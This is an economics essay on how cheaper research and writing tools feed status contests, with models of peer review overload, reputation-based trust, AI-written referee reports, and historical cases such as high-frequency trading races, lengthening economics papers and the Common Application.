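The evidence comes from code that people submitted to 28 machine-learning competitions on Kaggle between 2010 and 2021. A language model counted the creative and mechanical techniques in about 1,500 scripts. Participants with higher skill ratings used considerably more creative techniques than the others and about the same number of mechanical ones. This supports the assumption that ability matters mainly for creative work. But all the competitions took place before ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether stronger AI reduces creative work.

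### Growth when people compete for status

Tools may also improve in response to what people want from them. If people mainly want to outrank each other, inventors will profit from helping them do that. Cooper, Garcia-Penalosa and Funk (2001), in *Status Effects and Negative Utility Growth*, use this idea to explain why reported happiness has risen so little in countries that have become much richer.

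In an earlier version by Cooper and García-Peñalosa (1998), people buy an ordinary good, which is useful in itself, and a status good, which matters only in comparison with what their peers have:

utility = ln(q·y) + ln(ψ) × (peers who have less of the status good − peers who have more)

Here y is the amount of the ordinary good, q is its quality, and ψ is the prestige of the status good. Members of a peer group all have the same income and, as in the all-pay auction, choose their status spending at random. Someone who buys none of the status good loses the comparison with every peer, and in equilibrium nobody expects to be better off than someone who does this.

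In a group of five, raising prestige from 1 to 1.1 lowers each member's welfare by 4 × ln(1.1), or 0.38, which is as bad for them as a 32 per cent fall in the quality of the ordinary good. At a prestige of 1.1 they spend 30 per cent of their income on status, and at 1.21 they spend 49 per cent.

Firms employ a fixed number of researchers to improve either the status good or the ordinary good, and their profits depend on how much people spend on each. Every increase in prestige draws more spending to the status good and makes research on it more profitable. More researchers then work on it, which increases prestige further. In the long run, all researchers work on the status good, the ordinary good stops improving, and utility falls at a constant rate.

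The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that the status good has no use of its own and that discoveries about it don't help with anything else. It also assumes that prestige affects how people divide their spending, but the quality of the ordinary good does not. Cooper and García-Peñalosa acknowledge that if quality also attracted spending, utility could rise, fall or stay the same in the long run, although it would always grow more slowly than it could. They also note that real goods often provide both use and status. Academic papers are an example.

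Hopkins and Kornienko (2004), in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, let incomes differ within the group and define status as a person's rank in consumption of one visible good. They find that in a richer society almost everyone spends more on this good, and that people are worse off at each level of income. This finding compares people with the same income in two societies, so it does not show that people become worse off as their own incomes grow.

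In a simplified case, utility is ordinary consumption multiplied by the share of people one outranks, and incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100. In equilibrium, everyone spends half their income on the visible good. A person with an income of 80 keeps 40 for ordinary consumption and outranks 80 per cent of people. If all incomes double, that person keeps 80 out of 160 and still outranks 80 per cent, and so is better off. Someone whose income stays at 80 while everyone else's doubles still keeps 40 but outranks only 40 per cent, and so is worse off.

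The result changes if everyone's income rises by 20 instead. The person with 80 now has 100 but spends 60 on the visible good and still keeps only 40. Even the poorest can now spend 20 on it, so everyone above them has to spend 20 more to keep their rank, which uses up the whole gain. How a gain is distributed can therefore determine whether people compete it away, even when nobody's rank changes.

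Theories of this kind assume that only rank matters. Hopkins (2021) points out in *Cardinal Sins?* that people in these theories react only to those below them, whereas several studies find that the spending of the rich affects poorer people. If people care about how far behind they are, a rise in the incomes of the rich can make the middle classes spend more and leave them worse off. In academia, a few researchers who use a new tool to pull far ahead could similarly put pressure on everyone else, even if the ranking stays the same.

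Bosworth and Snower (2021), in *Technological Advance, Social Fragmentation and Welfare*, describe a different way society can lose. Technology makes it easier to produce goods for sale but hardly speeds up friendship or care, which inherently take time. As goods become easier to produce, people put less into relationships of mutual help and more into competing for status. Once status goods make up more than a certain share of production, further technological progress reduces welfare. In academia, the closest equivalents of friendship and care may be supervising students and commenting on colleagues' drafts.

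### Competing at something useful

People often compete for status by doing something valuable, but all these growth models treat the contest as useless to outsiders. *Social status and economic performance*, a 1998 survey, explains the view that societies use status to reward activities for which markets pay badly, such as basic research. Roger Congleton made a similar case in *Efficient status seeking* (1989). According to the newsletter *Some status games are worth playing*, he thought some status games are wasteful but others benefit people who do not play them. In the raffle, such benefits mean that b is above zero.

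In the model in *How Status Concerns Can Make Us Rich and Happy* (Strulik, 2013), competitive people care about how their wealth compares with the average, so they save more. Their savings add to the economy's capital, which raises everyone's wages. The comparison makes competitive people less happy by a fixed amount, while the gain in wages keeps growing, so in the long run a larger share of competitive people makes everyone better off. This also holds within one generation if status accounts for less than about 72 per cent of the weight that competitive people give to their later consumption, assuming that a generation lasts 25 years and people discount the future by 2 per cent a year.

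This happens because people compete by saving, and Strulik assumes that extra capital makes the whole economy more productive. There would be no such benefit if they competed by buying a status good, as in Cooper and García-Peñalosa. The two theories differ less in their view of human nature than in what they assume people have to do to get ahead. For research, the equivalent question is whether the work that wins a place also helps later researchers.

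People may also be able to choose how they compete. *The Importance of Social Status in a Rent-Seeking Society* (2024) considers people who can gain status by producing wealth or by fighting over existing wealth. The effect of a stronger desire for status depends on the number of contestants, how secure property is, and whether time spent fighting reduces production. A researcher may be able to fight harder without doing less research, but only if they have spare hours.

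*Polycentric status contests* (2026) offers a different reason for optimism. Where status is scarce, people have an incentive to create new ways of earning it, so markets tend to split the worst contests into several competing hierarchies and turn the most damaging ones into more useful ones. Governments often support a single hierarchy instead. Academic fields do split this way, and a researcher who would be ordinary in an old field can lead a new one, but this helps only if employers recognise the new hierarchy.

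## What changes when reviewers' time is the bottleneck?

So far, gatekeepers have mostly been able to judge whatever arrived. Extra submissions made more work for them but did not make their judgements worse. But most reviewers are volunteers, and a tool that speeds up writing doesn't give them more time to review. If they read less carefully as papers multiply, authors will change what they submit, and changes that help authors may harm readers.

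### Authors who judge their own papers

Some sorting happens before a paper reaches a journal, because authors have a rough idea of how good their work is. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, adapt a model of grant competitions to study this. Every author has a finished paper. A leading journal has a fixed number of places, and a large lesser journal publishes everything else. A place in the leading journal is worth v, and trying for one costs c, which includes the delay if the paper fails. An author therefore submits only if

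chance of acceptance ≥ c/v

Reviewers' scores equal the paper's quality plus a random error, and the journal accepts the highest scores until it is full.

Suppose 100 authors compete for 20 places, and a place is worth five times what an author gives up by trying for one. At the imaginary journal, where the proportions were the same and all papers were equally good, authors used up the whole value of the places. Now suppose that paper quality, authors' errors in judging it and reviewers' errors in judging it each have a standard deviation of 1. The model then gives 55 submissions, because the other 45 authors rate their chances below one in five and go straight to the lesser journal. Authors as a group keep 45 per cent of the value of the places.

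| | Reviewers' error | Submissions | Share of the prizes authors keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 55 | 45% |
| Reviewers' error doubles | 2 | 66 | 34% |
| Each author has two papers | 1 | 62 | 38% |
| Submitting costs half as much | 1 | 74 | 63% |
| The same, but extra work makes reviewers less accurate | 1.12 | 77 | 62% |
| The same, but reviewers' error halves | 0.5 | 63 | 68% |

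Less accurate reviewing attracts more submissions because it gives weaker papers a better chance. In tournaments, added luck left contestants better off because they worked less. Here the papers are already written, so added luck only increases submissions, which leaves authors worse off.

Doubling the number of papers adds only seven submissions, because authors become pickier about which papers they submit when there are more good ones. This protects reviewers' time only as long as authors can judge their own work, and an author who let AI write most of a paper may be less able to tell whether it is good.

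Making submission easier adds far more papers. Authors gain in this example because each attempt now takes half the effort. In general, the effect on authors could go either way, as Bergstrom and Gross note in *Will anyone review this paper?* (2025), an earlier version of their paper. Reviewers lose regardless, because they have 74 papers to read instead of 55.

### When does the loop tip?

More submissions also make reviewing less accurate, because editors must ask their best reviewers to do more or turn to worse ones. Less accurate reviewing then attracts more submissions. The fifth row of the table includes this loop, assuming that reviewers' error grows with the square root of their workload, as in one of Bergstrom and Gross's illustrations. Ten extra submissions then raise the error by about 0.06, which attracts roughly one more submission, and that one attracts a tenth of another. The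 loop increases the rise in submissions from 19 to 22.

If each extra submission attracts s further ones, the total increase is the original increase divided by 1 − s. In the example, s is about 0.12. If s were 0.5, the total would be double the original increase. At 1 or above, submissions would keep rising until every author submitted every paper. Bergstrom and Gross consider this unlikely under reasonable assumptions. Liu and Tan are more pessimistic. According to *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), they describe a "review death spiral" that ends in a sharp collapse, and find that only more precise reviewing can stabilise the system. The disagreement is largely about how fast accuracy falls as workload rises, and the square-root rule is only an illustration.

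Even when the loop doesn't reach a tipping point, it slows recovery from a one-off surge in submissions. Reviewing stays inaccurate for a while, which keeps submissions high, and that keeps reviewers busy.

Authors can also try several journals of similar standing. In Bergstrom and Gross's numerical example, replacing one leading journal with several improves the published papers but gives reviewers more work, because rejected papers are submitted again. In the extreme case, authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try as many journals as they like. Only the best 20 authors then submit, and they keep trying until they are accepted. Rejections only discourage everyone else from submitting. The weakest of the 20 has a one in five chance of acceptance each time, so needs five attempts on average, which together cost as much as the place is worth. If submitting costs half as much,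 journals have to become stricter to keep others out, and this author needs ten attempts on average. The author therefore saves nothing, and reviewers read the paper twice as often.

### Remedies for the loop

A journal can reject more papers without review. In Bergstrom and Gross's simulations of a single journal, this helps authors, readers and reviewers, provided the editor's first impression is reasonably accurate. But journals that share reviewers reject too few papers this way, because each journal gets the full benefit of the reports it requests, while tiring the reviewer affects all of them.

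A submission fee would also discourage weak papers, but it favours authors whose institutions can pay, and journals that compete for authors hesitate to charge one. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, found that 113 of 500 ranked economics journals charged a fee in July 2026, including 68 per cent of the top 50 and 2 per cent of the bottom 50. Authors who avoid a journal or are rejected by it usually try another, so a fee reduces reviewers' total work only if authors give up sooner or move to journals that ask for fewer reports.

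Paying reviewers would let journals buy more reviewing when submissions rise, which could break the loop. In small trials, payment has made reviewing faster, at least in the short run, but it may put off people who review out of a sense of duty.

Bergstrom and Gross also consider reducing the reward for publishing in selective journals. Only the ratio of a publication's value to the cost of submitting, v/c, determines who submits, so halving the value would exactly offset halving the cost. No single journal can do this, because universities and funders would have to give less weight to where a paper appears.

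### A higher bar takes longer to check

In the signalling example, doubling everyone's productivity doubled the amount of work that able researchers submitted. If a referee has to check that work, the time needed to evaluate it doubles too.

*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models an editor who sees a project's scope but not its quality, which only the researcher knows. Scope signals quality because weaker researchers find ambitious projects harder. As research gets easier to produce, the editor has to ask for ever broader projects to tell weak and strong researchers apart, and these take longer to review. Past some point, no finite supply of reviewers' time is enough to keep separating them. The editor then has to treat strong and weak researchers more alike, so more of the reviewing goes to weak work. Reviewers in the model volunteer because they want to contribute to science,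 so they respond by offering less time.

Once technology advances far enough, the amount of verified knowledge therefore stops rising and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. Society can still gain, because producing research takes fewer resources. In this model, the same progress would never reduce verified knowledge if the editor could see quality directly. Faster checking and more accurate first impressions both help.

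### Ignored, verified or trusted

Reputation gives readers a way to avoid checking. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, defines an author's reputation ρ as the probability that a paper by that author is correct. A reader who uses a correct result gains V, and one who uses a wrong result loses D. Checking costs c_v, which rises when many papers compete for the same attention. Readers then do the following:

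- ignore authors with ρ below c_v/V
- trust authors with ρ above 1 − c_v/D
- verify everyone in between

Kuhle takes V = 1 and D = 2, with reputations spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the cost of checking is 0.35, readers ignore authors with reputations below 0.35, check those between 0.35 and 0.82, and trust those above 0.82 without checking. When writing becomes easier, more papers compete for attention, the cost of checking rises, and the range of reputations in which readers check shrinks from both ends.

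The limits of the band depend only on one ratio:

readers' total attention × cost of writing a paper / attention needed to check a paper

Solving Kuhle's equations for an initial ratio of 0.75 gives the following results.

| Cost of writing | Attention needed to check | Ratio | Ignored below | Trusted above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.075 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
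| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | nobody | nobody |

As the time needed to write a paper approaches zero, both limits approach two-thirds and the share of papers that anyone checks falls to zero. A reader who trusts an author with a reputation of 0.75 uses a wrong result one time in four. But if AI speeds up checking as much as writing, nothing changes. If it speeds up checking more, the harm reverses, and in the last row readers once again check every paper, including those by unknown authors.

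There is evidence that reputation influenced reviewers before AI. Kuhle cites an experiment in which 23 per cent of referees recommended rejecting a paper that named only its Nobel laureate co-author. The figure was 48 per cent when the paper was anonymous and 65 per cent when it named only the junior co-author. The experiment does not show that reviewers rely more on reputation when writing takes less effort.

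Authors in Kuhle's model receive a benefit for every paper they write and another if readers use it. Halving the cost of writing raises their combined payoff by about 90 per cent in the example. An author with a reputation of 0.45 loses slightly, though Kuhle says that every author gains. This author is in the verified band before the cost falls and outside it afterwards. The author then writes 2 papers instead of 1.45, but their payoff falls from 1.05 to 1.00.

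Whether authors gain as a group depends on whether they are rewarded per paper or by rank. Kuhle gives publication counts in hiring as an example of the benefit, but hiring committees compare candidates. Suppose a fixed pot, worth 1 per author, is divided among authors in proportion to how many papers they write. If the cost of writing halves, each author writes 41 per cent more papers, still spends 0.5 on writing them and still keeps 0.5. Authors therefore gain nothing, and readers have more papers to read.

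### Reviewers who only appear to read

In Hakobyan's model, AI makes it easier to write referee reports as well as papers. A potential reviewer can decline, read the paper properly or submit an AI-written report without reading it. Accepting an invitation costs 0.08 in time and trouble. A report that looks like real work earns a reward of 0.25, such as the editor's good opinion, and proper reading takes further effort. If γ measures how plausible AI-written reports look, from 0 to 1, a reviewer who doesn't read gets

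0.25γ − 0.08

When γ is below 0.32, accepting an invitation without reading the paper has a negative payoff. People who would not read the paper therefore decline, and every report comes from someone who has read it. At 0.32 everyone accepts, and only one report in eight involves any reading.

No reviewer stops reading at the jump, although Hakobyan describes it as a collapse in reviewers' effort. The one in eight who read are the same people who accepted invitations to review before, but the editor can no longer tell them from the others. With two reviewers drawn at random, about three papers in four now get no real reading. An editor who remembers who used to write good reports could avoid much of the damage by continuing to invite them. As γ rises further, some of the conscientious reviewers stop reading.

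Authors meanwhile still compete on polish. Hakobyan's equation (10) says that an author adds polish until the cost of a little more equals what it adds to the expected prize. If an amount a of polish costs κa²/2, the equation becomes

κ·a = V·β·m·h

Here V is the value of a place and β is how much a unit of polish adds to the score of a reviewer who reads the paper. The share of reports based on real reading is m, and h measures how many papers have scores close to the bar. Solving for a gives what each author spends:

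a = V·β·m·h / κ
cost = κa²/2 = (V·β·m·h)² / (2κ)

When everyone polishes more, the scores and the bar rise together, so h does not depend on κ. Other things equal, halving κ doubles both the polish per author and its total cost. Nobody's chance of acceptance changes, so all the extra cost is waste. The results below use her parameters and a 30 per cent acceptance rate.

| | Every report based on reading | One report in eight based on reading |
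|---|---|---|
| Cost of polish per author | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| The same if κ halves | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Author's expected payoff | −0.09 | 0.29 |
| Average quality of accepted papers | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Authors gain at the jump because polish hardly matters when few people read the paper. Editors and readers lose about 0.07 in quality for every author who submits, on a scale from 0 to 1 where drawing lots would give an average of 0.50. The jump saves each author 0.38 of the value of a place. On these figures, society loses only if readers value a unit of quality more than five or six times as much as an author values a place.

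However, this saving is an overestimate because Hakobyan's model assumes that all authors submit. Before the jump, they spend 0.39 for an expected prize of 0.30, so many would do better not to submit.

The doubling also assumes that polish has no diminishing returns. If instead each doubling of polish added the same number of points to the score, the cost would be V·β·m·h/2 for any κ, so the waste would stay the same, as in the contests where only ratios of output matter. Once further polish adds nothing to the score, making polish easier to produce would reduce the waste.

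### How firm is the reversal in editorial policy?

Hakobyan advises editors to tighten acceptance while reviewers read submissions, and to loosen it and add detection once most do not. Both recommendations depend on details.

The first half holds only if authors save more on polish than they lose in chances of acceptance. Hakobyan approximates the distribution of scores by a normal curve, under which cutting the acceptance rate by one percentage point lowers an author's expected prize by 0.010 and saves about 0.012 in polish. But the calibration assumes that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes the saving only 0.006, so authors lose from the tighter standard. A place would have to be worth about 1.7 instead of 1 for the advice to leave them better off.

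Acceptance changes little in the second half. If the editor detects and discards half of the AI-written reports, the share of reports based on reading rises from 12.5 to 22 per cent. Polish then matters more, and its cost per author rises from 0.010 to 0.019. Raising the acceptance rate from 30 to about 31 per cent would compensate authors for the increase.

Hakobyan also assumes that reviewers don't expect the editor to check their reports. If they did, detection would work much better. A reviewer who is caught gets no reward and incurs a penalty of 0.05. If half of AI-written reports are detected, sending one is worthwhile only if γ is at least 0.84. If 57 per cent are detected, it is never worthwhile, even if the reports look perfect. The people who used to decline would decline again, and every report would come from someone who had read the paper. Editors who announce their checks and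 carry them out may therefore not need to compensate authors. Detection would still have drawbacks, including the harm to honest reviewers who are wrongly accused.

### If AI improves the research

Hakobyan assumes that AI only polishes papers, arguing that the language models of early 2026 made no new substantive contributions. That assumption is out of date, since AI systems proved major open theorems later that year. Bichler and Gopal also cite a twelve-week experiment in which 936 AI agents each produced a study. In blind comparisons, these studies scored higher than recent human preprints on rigour but lower on novelty and significance.

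If AI raises the quality of every paper by the same amount, the ranking of papers does not change, so authors put as much effort into polish as before and gain nothing. Readers get the whole improvement. In Hakobyan's example, a rise of 0.23 in quality would make up for the loss of real reviewing at the jump. If AI also made papers more alike in quality, choosing the right ones would matter less, and so would the loss of reviewers' attention.

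Better research does not remove the bottleneck, because someone still has to check which results are correct. A referee needs almost no time to verify a proof that a computer can check, but may need weeks to verify an empirical study. In Kuhle's terms, AI may therefore have raised the ratio in parts of mathematics and lowered it in fields where checking means repeating an experiment.

### If AI does the checking

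In Hakobyan's model, AI-written reports contain no information. If they were instead as accurate as those of a human who reads the paper, the average quality of accepted papers would return to 0.77. Authors would also go back to spending 0.39 on polish, unless the AI ignored it. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, by contrast, accurate AI reviewing helps authors too. Halving reviewers' error reduces submissions from 74 to 63, because researchers with weak papers no longer think they might get accepted by luck.

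The evidence that AI can do reviewers' work is mixed. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* reports that AI reviews are informative about paper quality, and more so with stronger models. The AAAI conference has used AI reviews on live submissions, but as extra input to the human process (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). In the experiment with 936 agents, referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Access to data and code may matter more. Technical checks also let through papers that are correct but trivial. Bichler and Gopal find that judging significance as well becomes more valuable as such papers become more common relative to flawed ones.

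Kuhle also warns that AI reviewers may share the errors of AI authors. Suppose careful researchers are right 80 per cent of the time, and a reader asks an AI to summarise the majority view in a large literature. The summary is reliable as long as fewer than 37.5 per cent of the papers repeat one AI's answer. If an AI referee lets through only half of the papers that disagree with it, the limit falls to about 17 per cent. If it lets through fewer than a quarter, the summary repeats the AI's errors even when no author has used AI. Kuhle proposes basing summaries on unrefereed preprints, which restores the limit to 37.5 per cent but cannot raise it above that. This result assumes that the referee judges papers by whether it agrees with them. A referee who reruns the code or checks the proof would not filter out correct dissent in this way.

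### Papers nobody has time to read

When reviewers cannot read every paper, a journal can reject the rest or let a machine check them. Another paper by Fourie, *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026), compares the two options. In its main example, reviewers read a quarter of the papers and judge them perfectly. The machine passes 75 per cent of good papers and 20 per cent of bad ones. Readers see only whether a paper has the journal's stamp, so the stamp is worth the difference in average quality between papers with and without it.

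| Good papers in 100 | Papers nobody reads | Good papers among the stamped | Good papers among the unstamped | Value of the stamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | rejected | 100% | 16% | 0.84 |
| 20 | checked by machine | 58% | 5% | 0.52 |
| 60 | rejected | 100% | 53% | 0.47 |
| 60 | checked by machine | 89% | 25% | 0.64 |

Rejecting unread papers keeps bad ones from getting the stamp, but it also denies the stamp to many good papers, so lacking it counts less against a paper. When more than 41 per cent of papers are good, the stamp is worth more under machine checking than under a policy of rejecting unread papers.

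This changes once authors can run the same machine before they submit and fix whatever it flags. If only some do this, the value of the stamp equals the fee for it plus the cost of fixing a paper divided by the share of papers that go to the machine. With no fee, a fixing cost of 0.3 and 20 per cent of papers good, 75 per cent of papers go to the machine. The stamp is then worth 0.3/0.75 = 0.4, down from 0.52 when nobody prepared for the check. If the cost of fixing is low enough, every paper passes and readers learn nothing from the check. Rejecting unread papers then gives the more valuable stamp whenever fewer than half of all papers are good.

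The value of the stamp is what one author gains from having it. Fourie does not treat it as a measure of welfare, and the average reward across all authors is the same under both rules. The model assumes that a paper rejected unread never gets another journal's stamp. In practice many would, which would weaken the case for machine checking and give reviewers elsewhere more to read.

*AI and Publication Commons* (2026), a working paper by Atalay Atasu of the business school INSEAD, proposes treating AI-assisted papers differently from the start. In its model, AI attracts more submissions to leading journals, reviewers become overloaded and make more mistakes, and publication loses value. If journals can see who used AI, they can achieve the best possible outcome by charging for submissions and AI use and paying reviewers. If they can't, they can offer a second, AI-assisted review track. Researchers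 who used AI choose this track voluntarily, partly because they may prefer less exact reviewing, and the journal recovers much of the lost value. Both schemes rely on a clear difference between papers written with and without AI. As more researchers use AI for at least part of their work, that difference becomes less useful for deciding which papers need a careful human reader.

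## Did earlier technologies have this effect?

Traders, economists, students and grant applicants acquired much better tools between the 1970s and the 2010s, while the prizes they competed for stayed scarce. To show that competition used up the benefit, researchers need evidence that output per contestant rose, that the prizes did not grow, and that contestants did not spend less time or money competing. The last is the hardest to show, because few people record how long a paper or an application takes them.

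### Faster trading

High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second. One of their trades involves a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York, which both track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. When the price of the contract jumps, the fund is briefly too cheap, and whoever reacts first can buy the fund, sell the contract and keep the difference.

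Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured how long such gaps lasted. According to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the median fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011 as traders got faster, but the profit per gap stayed the same.

The exchange processes orders one at a time, so one firm wins even if several see the news at the same instant and have identical equipment. This makes the contest very close to an all-pay auction, where a uniform gain helps nobody. Luck matters slightly more in practice. In about 4 per cent of races on the London Stock Exchange, small random delays in the exchange's computers let a firm win even though its message arrived just after the first loser's.

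That figure comes from Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*. Ordinary market records leave out orders that fail, so they don't show who lost a race. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message that traders and the exchange sent each other about 350 large British companies over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to trade. Traders raced for shares in each of the hundred largest companies 537 times a day on average, or about once a minute. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average prize was about £2, or roughly £1,100 a day per company. Races accounted for about 22 per cent of trading in these shares, and Aquilina and colleagues estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake in races across the world's stock markets.

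Other investors pay for these prizes. Firms that post prices for buying and selling lose money when a faster firm trades at a price they have not had time to update, and they cover the loss by charging everyone a little more. In the London data, the cost of a £10,000 trade was just over £3. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that it would be about 50p, or 17 per cent, lower without the races.

This evidence does not show how much of the prize the traders keep. The $5 billion is the prize firms compete for, and it does not measure what they have spent on microwave links, undersea cables, specialised chips and space next to exchanges. Six firms won 82 per cent of the London races, and Aquilina and colleagues cite Swedish evidence that relatively faster firms earn significantly more. A firm with a lasting lead may well keep part of the prize, as the first users of a new tool do in the raffle.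 The steady profit per gap shows only that more speed did not enlarge the prize for traders as a group.

Defenders of high-frequency trading reply that computers also made trading much cheaper, and Aquilina and colleagues agree that the change from human to electronic trading brought clear improvements. But most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when computers were replacing people on trading floors, and much of the race from 97 milliseconds to 7 came later. Outsiders therefore appear to have gained a lot from the first stage and little from the second. Some of that pattern might have appeared without a race, since costs that have already fallen a long way have less room to fall. Still, it fits Glode and Ordoñez's distinction between using technology to create value and using it to take value from others.

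Research is unlikely to be such a pure case. Closing a price gap 90 milliseconds sooner is worth almost nothing to anyone but the winner, but a paper that appears a year sooner or includes one more test may be useful to its readers.

### Longer papers in economics journals

Economists got word processors, statistical software and the internet within about thirty years, and throughout that time they competed for space in the same few journals. Ellison read old index cards at the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* to find out how its handling of accepted papers had changed.

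| Year of publication | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions per paper | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Months the author took over the first revision | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Months from submission to acceptance | 3.6 | 8.1 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 11.6 |

The last row drops in the 1990s because new editors began handling many revisions without referees. Most other leading journals kept getting slower. At *Econometrica* and the *Review of Economic Studies*, for example, the time from submission to acceptance rose from 6–12 months in the early 1970s to 24–30 months in the late 1990s.

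In 1970, an extensive revision usually meant having the paper retyped. By 1997, authors could change a paragraph or rerun a regression in minutes, yet they took more than twice as long over the first revision and had more revisions to make. If they spent that extra time working, the new tools saved economists no time. But the papers may also have sat untouched for part of it. *Publishing Economics* (Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson, 2021) found that much of the delay in economics publishing comes from authors who are slow to revise.

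Software is also unlikely to have started the trend, because revisions per paper doubled during the 1960s and word processors became common only around 1980. Ellison looked for a later effect by comparing theoretical and empirical papers. Word processors make both easier to revise, but statistical software helps only with empirical ones, so if software had led journals to ask for more, empirical papers should have slowed down more. Across more than 2,000 papers, he found no such difference within journals in any decade. He also asked editors whether they had deliberately lengthened the process. None said they had, and even most long-serving editors seemed unaware of how much it had changed. The *Journal of Political Economy*'s editors did notice a five-month increase in 1981 and called it "a most unsatisfactory trend".

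Editors can raise standards without meaning to, so their surprise does not rule out an arms race among authors. The comparison between types of paper could also miss an effect that spread from one type to another. If empirical papers became more thorough, theorists competing for the same journal pages would have had to do more too. Ellison admits that he had no particularly good way to test the explanation and suspects that software accounts for some of the slowdown, though not much.

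His other explanations do not explain much of the slowdown either. The time from submission to acceptance at most leading journals rose by 12 to 18 months. Longer papers account for about two months of this, more co-authors for a week or two, and stiffer competition for three or four months. Well over half remains unexplained. His theory that referees' norms drift by themselves, and would have become more demanding even without new software, may explain some of it.

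Competition for places in the leading journals stiffened before 2000, but not mainly because there were more authors. Submissions to four of the five leading journals showed no dramatic upward trend between 1970 and the late 1990s. However, three of the five published fewer articles in the 1990s than in the 1970s, and a place in the top five became more valuable. In 1970 and 1980, articles in the best field journals and the next tier of general journals typically received about 30 per cent fewer citations than articles in the top five. By 1998, the gap was about 70 per cent.

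Submissions to the top five economics journals rose from about 2,800 in 1990 to 5,800 in 2011, with most of the increase after 2000 (Card and DellaVigna, 2013, *Nine Facts about Top Journals in Economics*). The number of articles published fell from about 400 a year in the late 1970s to about 300. The acceptance rate fell from about 15 to 6 per cent, mostly because of the extra submissions. It would have fallen to about 8 per cent even if the journals had still published 400 articles a year.

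Card and DellaVigna converted every article to a standard page size and found that the average length rose from 16 pages in the early 1970s to 45.5 in 2011–12. Multiplying length by the number of articles shows that the top five journals published about two and a half times as many pages as before, but fewer papers, because each was longer. A paper among the shortest tenth in 2012 was longer than one among the longest tenth in the early 1970s.

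Co-authorship softened the competition. The average number of authors per paper rose from 1.3 to 2.2, so published pages per author rose by about two-thirds rather than threefold. The top five journals published between 400 and 550 authors a year until the late 1990s and at least 600 in 2010 and 2011, counting someone with two articles twice. If hiring committees value a shared paper as much as a sole-authored one, the prize has grown slightly, but by much less than the number of submissions.

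Readers probably kept some of the gain. Longer papers receive more citations, and Hadavand and colleagues found that an additional round of revision at the top journals also brings more citations. For a given number of rounds, papers that journals held for longer did no better, and those that authors took longer to revise had less impact. Citations are an imperfect guide to value, because editors may give more space to papers that would have attracted attention anyway.

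The internet seems to have helped some authors more than others. Ellison's *Is Peer Review in Decline?* shows that the share of top-journal papers written by economists at the highest-ranked departments fell over about a decade. Several of his findings are consistent with the idea that well-known authors could now reach readers online without a journal, while new economists without a reputation still had to compete for journal space.

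It remains unclear how much of the rise in standards came from better tools and how much from more authors or stronger incentives. Card and DellaVigna describe the trends without testing their causes. Submissions surged while the internet was spreading, but the timing alone does not distinguish the effect of easier writing from that of growth in the number of economists trying to publish in these journals.

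### One form for many colleges

The Common Application is a form that American students can fill in once and send to many colleges. Fifteen colleges started it in 1975, and about 700 used it by 2016. Its effects are easier to isolate than those of word processors because it reduced one specific thing, the time it takes to apply to one more college, and because colleges joined in different years.

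*Reducing Frictions in College Admissions* (Knight and Schiff, 2022) uses yearly data on American four-year colleges from 1990 to 2016. It compares changes at colleges after they joined the Common Application with changes at colleges that had not joined. Because colleges that join may differ from those that never do, it also makes a narrower comparison with colleges that joined three to five years later.

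| Change after joining | Compared with all colleges | Compared with later joiners |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | +12% | +11% |
| Offers of a place | +11% | +8% |
| Share of offers that students accept | −9% | −7% |
| Share of applicants who get an offer | about −1% | −3% |
| Share of students from other states | +1.4 points | +0.6 points |

The effect on the share of applicants who get an offer is statistically significant only in the second comparison. An earlier study of public colleges by Liu, Ehrenberg and Mrdjenovic, covering 1975 to 2005, also found more applications and fewer accepted offers, but the changes were at most about half as large. Research for Action (2026), an American education research organisation, cites both studies in concluding that the form had these effects.

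Knight and Schiff's theory suggests that students could lose from the change, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two colleges have 15 places each, and each is the first choice of 50 students. A student values a place at their first choice at 100 and a place at the other college at 80. If students apply only to their first choice, each has a 30 per cent chance of getting in. A second application would add 0.7 × 0.3 × 80 = 16.8 to a student's expected value, so if it costs 17, nobody makes one.

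Now suppose a common form cuts the cost of the second application to 10, so all 100 students apply to both colleges. Some get two offers and turn one down, so each college makes about 16 offers to fill its 15 places. A student's chance of an offer from each college falls to about 16 per cent.

| | One application each | Two applications each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value from the preferred college | 30 | 16.3 |
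| Expected value from the other college | 0 | 10.9 |
| Cost of the second application | 0 | 10 |
| What the student keeps, before the cost of the first application | 30 | 17.3 |

Students lose almost 13. Most of this is the cost of the second application, but nearly 3 comes from more students ending up at the college they like less, and they would lose that even if the second application were free. Each student is still right to apply to both colleges, because a student who applied to only one would expect just 16.3.

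In Knight and Schiff's own baseline model, students also learn more about colleges after applying, such as from a campus visit or a financial aid offer, so having two offers is worth more. A small fall in the cost of a second application still makes every student worse off, because students are indifferent in equilibrium between one application and two, and one application costs the same as before but is less likely to succeed.

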